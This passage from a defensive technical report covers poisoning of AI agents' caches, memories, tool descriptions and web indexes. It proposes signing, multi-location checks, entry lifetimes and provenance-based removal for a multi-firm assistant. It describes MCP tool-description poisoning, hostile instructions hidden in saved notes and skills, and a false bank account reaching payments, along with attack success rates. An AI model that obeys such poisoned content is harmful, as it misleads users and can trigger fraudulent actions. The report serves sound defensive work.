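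SLSA suggests two checks that might have exposed the attack. Both jobs that published the malicious packages ended in failure, so an alert for packages from failed jobs could have caught them within minutes. An independent group could also rebuild the package from its source on separate machines. If the project's builds are reproducible, a poisoned build would differ from the clean rebuild.

A signature can also be valid but out of date. The Update Framework's *Security* addresses this with rules for software update systems. Trust in a signer covers only certain files and expires unless someone renews it. The system can require several signers to agree, so that one stolen key isn't enough to get a file accepted. A client never accepts a file older than one it has already seen. An agent could apply the same rules to any signed entry in a shared cache.

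### Signatures on tool descriptions and agent names

An agent chooses a tool partly by reading the description that the tool's server supplies. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) found that agent software copies these descriptions into the model's prompt unchanged, and that the Model Context Protocol attaches no machine-readable security information to them. A server can also change a description after a user has approved the tool.

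*ETDI* (2025) proposes signed tool descriptions with fixed version numbers. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) recommends checking the signature when the agent loads the tool and again at every call. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes a related extension that would check servers before admitting them. Until such a standard exists, a vendor can store a fingerprint of each approved description and block the tool if the text changes. This would catch later changes but not a description that was already malicious when the vendor approved it.

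Other proposals would give agents names in DNS. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, 2025) proposes combining DNS-style names with certificates. Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues (2026), who work for Verisign, the company that runs .com, describe DNS-AID in *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents*. DNS-AID requires DNSSEC and publishes a fingerprint of the agent's certificate in DNS. Using data on existing web services and tool servers, they estimate that a signed record with an agent's address, abilities and certificate fingerprint would take 1,026 bytes, within the recommended maximum of 1,232. Replacing the RSA signature in their estimate with an ML-DSA-44 one would raise the total to about 3,190 bytes.

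Like any DNSSEC record, a signed agent name proves who published it but not that the agent is honest or suitable. *AgentDNS* (2025) adds a central server that finds agents by comparing a user's request with the agents' descriptions. The best match may still be the wrong agent, and such mismatches are also the main difficulty with semantic caches.

### Content that nobody can usefully sign

Most web pages carry no signature that a later reader can check. Web encryption lets the crawler confirm which site it reached, but that proof doesn't stay with the stored copy. An agent that reads the copy has to trust the index operator's record of its source.

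A generated answer has no natural party to sign it, since a vendor's signature would cover poisoned answers too. A record of the model, the full prompt and the documents behind the answer would be more useful than a signature. If the hospital's assistant answered a question about leave from the personnel office's policy, the software could check that the policy is genuine and current, but it would have no document to check if the answer came only from the model's training.

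### Fetching data from several places

When certificate authorities can't verify data by signature, they check it from more than one place on the internet. Before issuing a certificate, they confirm that the applicant controls the domain, often by looking for a random value in its DNS records or on its website. Attackers have fooled such checks by diverting internet traffic near the authority. A diversion often affects only part of the internet, so repeating the check from elsewhere can expose it.

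All 22 certificate authorities that voted on the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) supported making this compulsory. The forum is the body in which certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* introduce the rule in stages:

| From | Remote locations required | If more than one disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | 2 | The authority may still issue the certificate |
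| 15 September 2025 | 2 | It must refuse |
| 15 March 2026 | 3 | It must refuse |
| 15 June 2026 | 4 | It must refuse |
| 15 December 2026 | 5 | It must refuse |

The locations must be at least 500 kilometres apart, and they may not share a DNS cache. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of fooling each location independently. With four remote locations, the attacker must fool the authority's main location and at least three of the others. The chance is

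0.1 × (0.1⁴ + 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9) = 0.00037

or about 0.04%. If all the locations used one poisoned cache, they would all agree on the false record, and the chance would return to 10%.

The authority can compare results easily because it knows what value to expect. Hubert objected to asking each DNS question twice because large sites give different genuine answers. That objection doesn't apply to the authority, but it would apply to a crawler, since many web pages vary by region. Fetching a page from several networks could reveal tampering along one route, but a page that is hostile at its source would look the same from everywhere. Asking one model the same question five times doesn't provide independent evidence, since the model may repeat the same mistake.

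### When a check fails

For six months, certificate authorities could issue a certificate despite a failed check, which gave them time to find faults before they had to refuse. A vendor could introduce its own checks in the same way. But an optional check doesn't stop an attacker, as Ben-Simhon and Klein showed by leaving the cookie out of forged DNS replies. The vendor therefore needs a list of sources known to sign, so that its software treats a missing signature from one of them as a failure.

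When a cache entry fails a check, the software can treat it as a miss and fetch or compute it again, which is less disruptive than refusing the user's request. An attacker could overload the service by causing many failed checks, so the vendor should limit how often entries are refetched or recomputed.

Saved notes often have no original source to check, so the software may have to ask the user. In Motwani's simulation, attacks on Llama succeeded 4.7% of the time when the user approved one bad request in ten, and 15.3% when the user approved half. If the user can't confirm a fact, the assistant can still use it in a clearly marked draft, but shouldn't use it for payments or other actions that are hard to reverse.

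### How long an entry should last

A short lifetime limits how long a false entry can do harm. But if an attacker can write only when an entry expires, as with DNS records before Kaminsky's method, a short lifetime also gives the attacker more attempts. Suppose the attacker tries at every expiry and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in 30 days is then 26% with a one-day lifetime and 99.9% with a one-hour lifetime. If each false entry lasts its full lifetime, the expected time with a false entry in the cache is 7.2 hours in both cases, or 1% of the 30 days.

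The longer lifetime is then safer against this attacker if a single use of a poisoned entry is enough to do the harm, as with a payment or a stolen password. The shorter one is better if the main danger is a single mistake that keeps misleading people.

A long lifetime offers no such protection when an attacker can write at any time, as with semantic caches. The same is true of certificates, since anyone can apply for one on any day. The CA/Browser Forum is cutting the maximum lifetime of a website certificate from 398 days before March 2026 to 47 days from March 2029.

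Expiry also removes useful entries. When Motwani's software deleted untrusted notes after 20 sessions, three models that had previously lost nothing lacked a needed fact for 1% to 4% of requests.

### Removing an entry and everything made from it

Deleting a false web page from an index does not delete the summaries, cached answers and notes that an assistant made from it. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested six agent memory systems after a source was deleted, corrected or replaced, and found that between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries remained in use. Saved skills, the reusable procedures an agent writes for itself, cause the same problem. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites tests in which 80% of attacks through such skills still worked after the poisoned records were removed.

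Zhao and colleagues' repair first withdraws the source and everything derived from it. The software then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources and tests each replacement before use. No affected entry stayed in use, but this result assumes a complete record of what each entry was derived from. The software rebuilt only 5% to 45% of the entries it tried to replace, depending on the task and the kind of change.

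*Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that summaries written without such a record have already destroyed the trail that a deletion would follow. An agent that asks a model which inputs it used may miss some. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, instead count everything the model saw while writing as an input. They encrypt each entry with a key that depends on its inputs' keys. In simplified form,

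k = H(k₁, …, kₘ, r)

where k₁ to kₘ are the keys of the inputs and r is a secret for the new entry. Destroying a source's key makes everything derived from it unreadable, even in old backups. Ameur and colleagues tested this on conversations containing 71 secrets that a user later asked the agent to forget. An attacker who obtained all the files and current keys recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion and none with the linked keys. The method can't remove a secret that the user repeated in another message or that someone copied out earlier.

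The rule also deletes harmless entries if any of their input messages was deleted. If a user deletes a random share p of messages, an entry written from f messages has about a (1 − p)^f chance of surviving. Deleting 1% of messages should remove about 4% of entries written from four messages and 63% of those written from 100. Ameur and colleagues measured losses of 3.8% with four-message inputs and 73.0% with summaries of whole sessions that also drew on earlier summaries. An assistant that writes entries from small groups of messages is therefore much easier to repair.

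A note may also contain both a true fact and a hostile instruction. *memorywire* (2026) found that no automatic method it tested could remove such instructions without also deleting the fact, and it sets these notes aside for a person to review. Chen and colleagues asked agents to repair poisoned memories without losing required facts, and the agents succeeded in 56.1% of cases.

### An assistant for 200 firms

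Suppose a vendor runs one assistant for 200 firms, including the hospital and the insurer. The table shows a possible design. A published test or incident supports each choice marked E, and choices marked I are inferences. All the lifetimes are inferences, and the vendor should adjust them to its own traffic.

| Cache | Who may write | Key | Check before use | Shared by | Lifetime (I) | Removal |
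|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix results for the vendor's instructions | The vendor (I) | SHA-256 of the text, model and adapter (E) | Exact key match (E) | All 200 firms (E) | Until the instructions change | Delete and recompute (I) |
| Prefix results for a firm's text | That firm's requests (I) | The same, plus the firm's secret salt (I) | Exact key match (E) | One firm (E) | Minutes | Change the salt (I) |
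| Semantic cache | The firm's users, or only a named office on sensitive subjects (I) | The firm, then similar meaning (I) | Deletion Gain and Answer Check (E) | One firm (E) | One day, or until a source changes | Delete all answers made from the source (E) |
| Public web index | The vendor's crawler (I) | Address and text fingerprint (I) | Software stops the text from starting an action (E) | All 200 firms (I) | One week | Withdraw the page and everything made from it (E) |
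| Index of a firm's documents | Staff who may edit them (I) | Firm, document and version (I) | The user's current access rights (I) | People who may open the document (I) | Until the document changes | Withdraw the document and everything made from it (E) |
| Saved memory | The user, or the assistant with a source label (E) | Firm, user and subject (I) | Enforced label, with confirmation before an action (E) | One user (I) | 30 days for outside facts | Delete by source, with review of mixed notes (E) |
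| Tool descriptions | The tool's maker, with the vendor's approval (I) | Tool, version and text fingerprint (I) | Fingerprint compared at every call (I) | All 200 firms, if public (I) | As the server states | Block that version (I) |
| Package and build cache | Trusted jobs only (E) | Hash of the package or build inputs (I) | Pinned hashes, and no restored cache in releases (E) | One project (I) | One week | Empty it and rebuild on a clean machine (I) |

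If each of the 200 firms relies on 15 outside facts, as in Motwani's simulation, its users will answer about 15 questions, or 3,000 in total. The vendor could avoid most of these questions by sharing one firm's confirmations with the rest, but one careless clerk could then approve a false account number for every firm.

Now suppose the vendor learns on Thursday that a supplier's page, collected on Monday, contained a false bank account. It should:

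1. Remove the page from the shared index so that no other assistant reads it.
2. Search each firm's records for answers and notes that came from the page, directly or through other notes, and withdraw them.
3. Rebuild what it can from other sources, and ask the firm's staff for facts that have no other source.
4. List the payments and other actions that used the withdrawn entries, and tell the affected firms, since deleting a note doesn't reverse a payment.
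5. Repeat some of the original questions to confirm that the false account no longer appears.

Without a record of inputs, the vendor would have to delete everything the assistant had written for all 200 firms since Monday or risk leaving copies of the false account in use.

### Who can adopt each measure

| Who has to act | Measures |
|---|---|
| The vendor alone | Provenance records, enforced labels, separate caches, lifetimes, removal by source, releases without a build cache, fetching from several networks |
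| The vendor, where publishers already sign | Checks on package attestations and DNSSEC signatures |
| The vendor and each firm | Confirmation of outside facts, named offices for sensitive subjects |
| The vendor and tool makers | Signed tool descriptions |
| Website owners and index operators | Signatures that stay with stored web pages |
| Domain owners, registries and makers of agent software | Signed agent names in DNS |

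The measures lower in the table face the same bootstrap problem as DNSSEC, since few publishers will sign until readers check signatures. Certificate authorities partly avoided this problem because the CA/Browser Forum could bind all of them at once. The forum also used this power to require them to validate DNSSEC wherever a domain has it (CA/Browser Forum, 2025).

Of the measures a vendor can take alone, keeping provenance records should come first. Enforced labels and removal by source both depend on these records, and the vendor can't reliably work out afterwards where the notes its assistant has already written came from.
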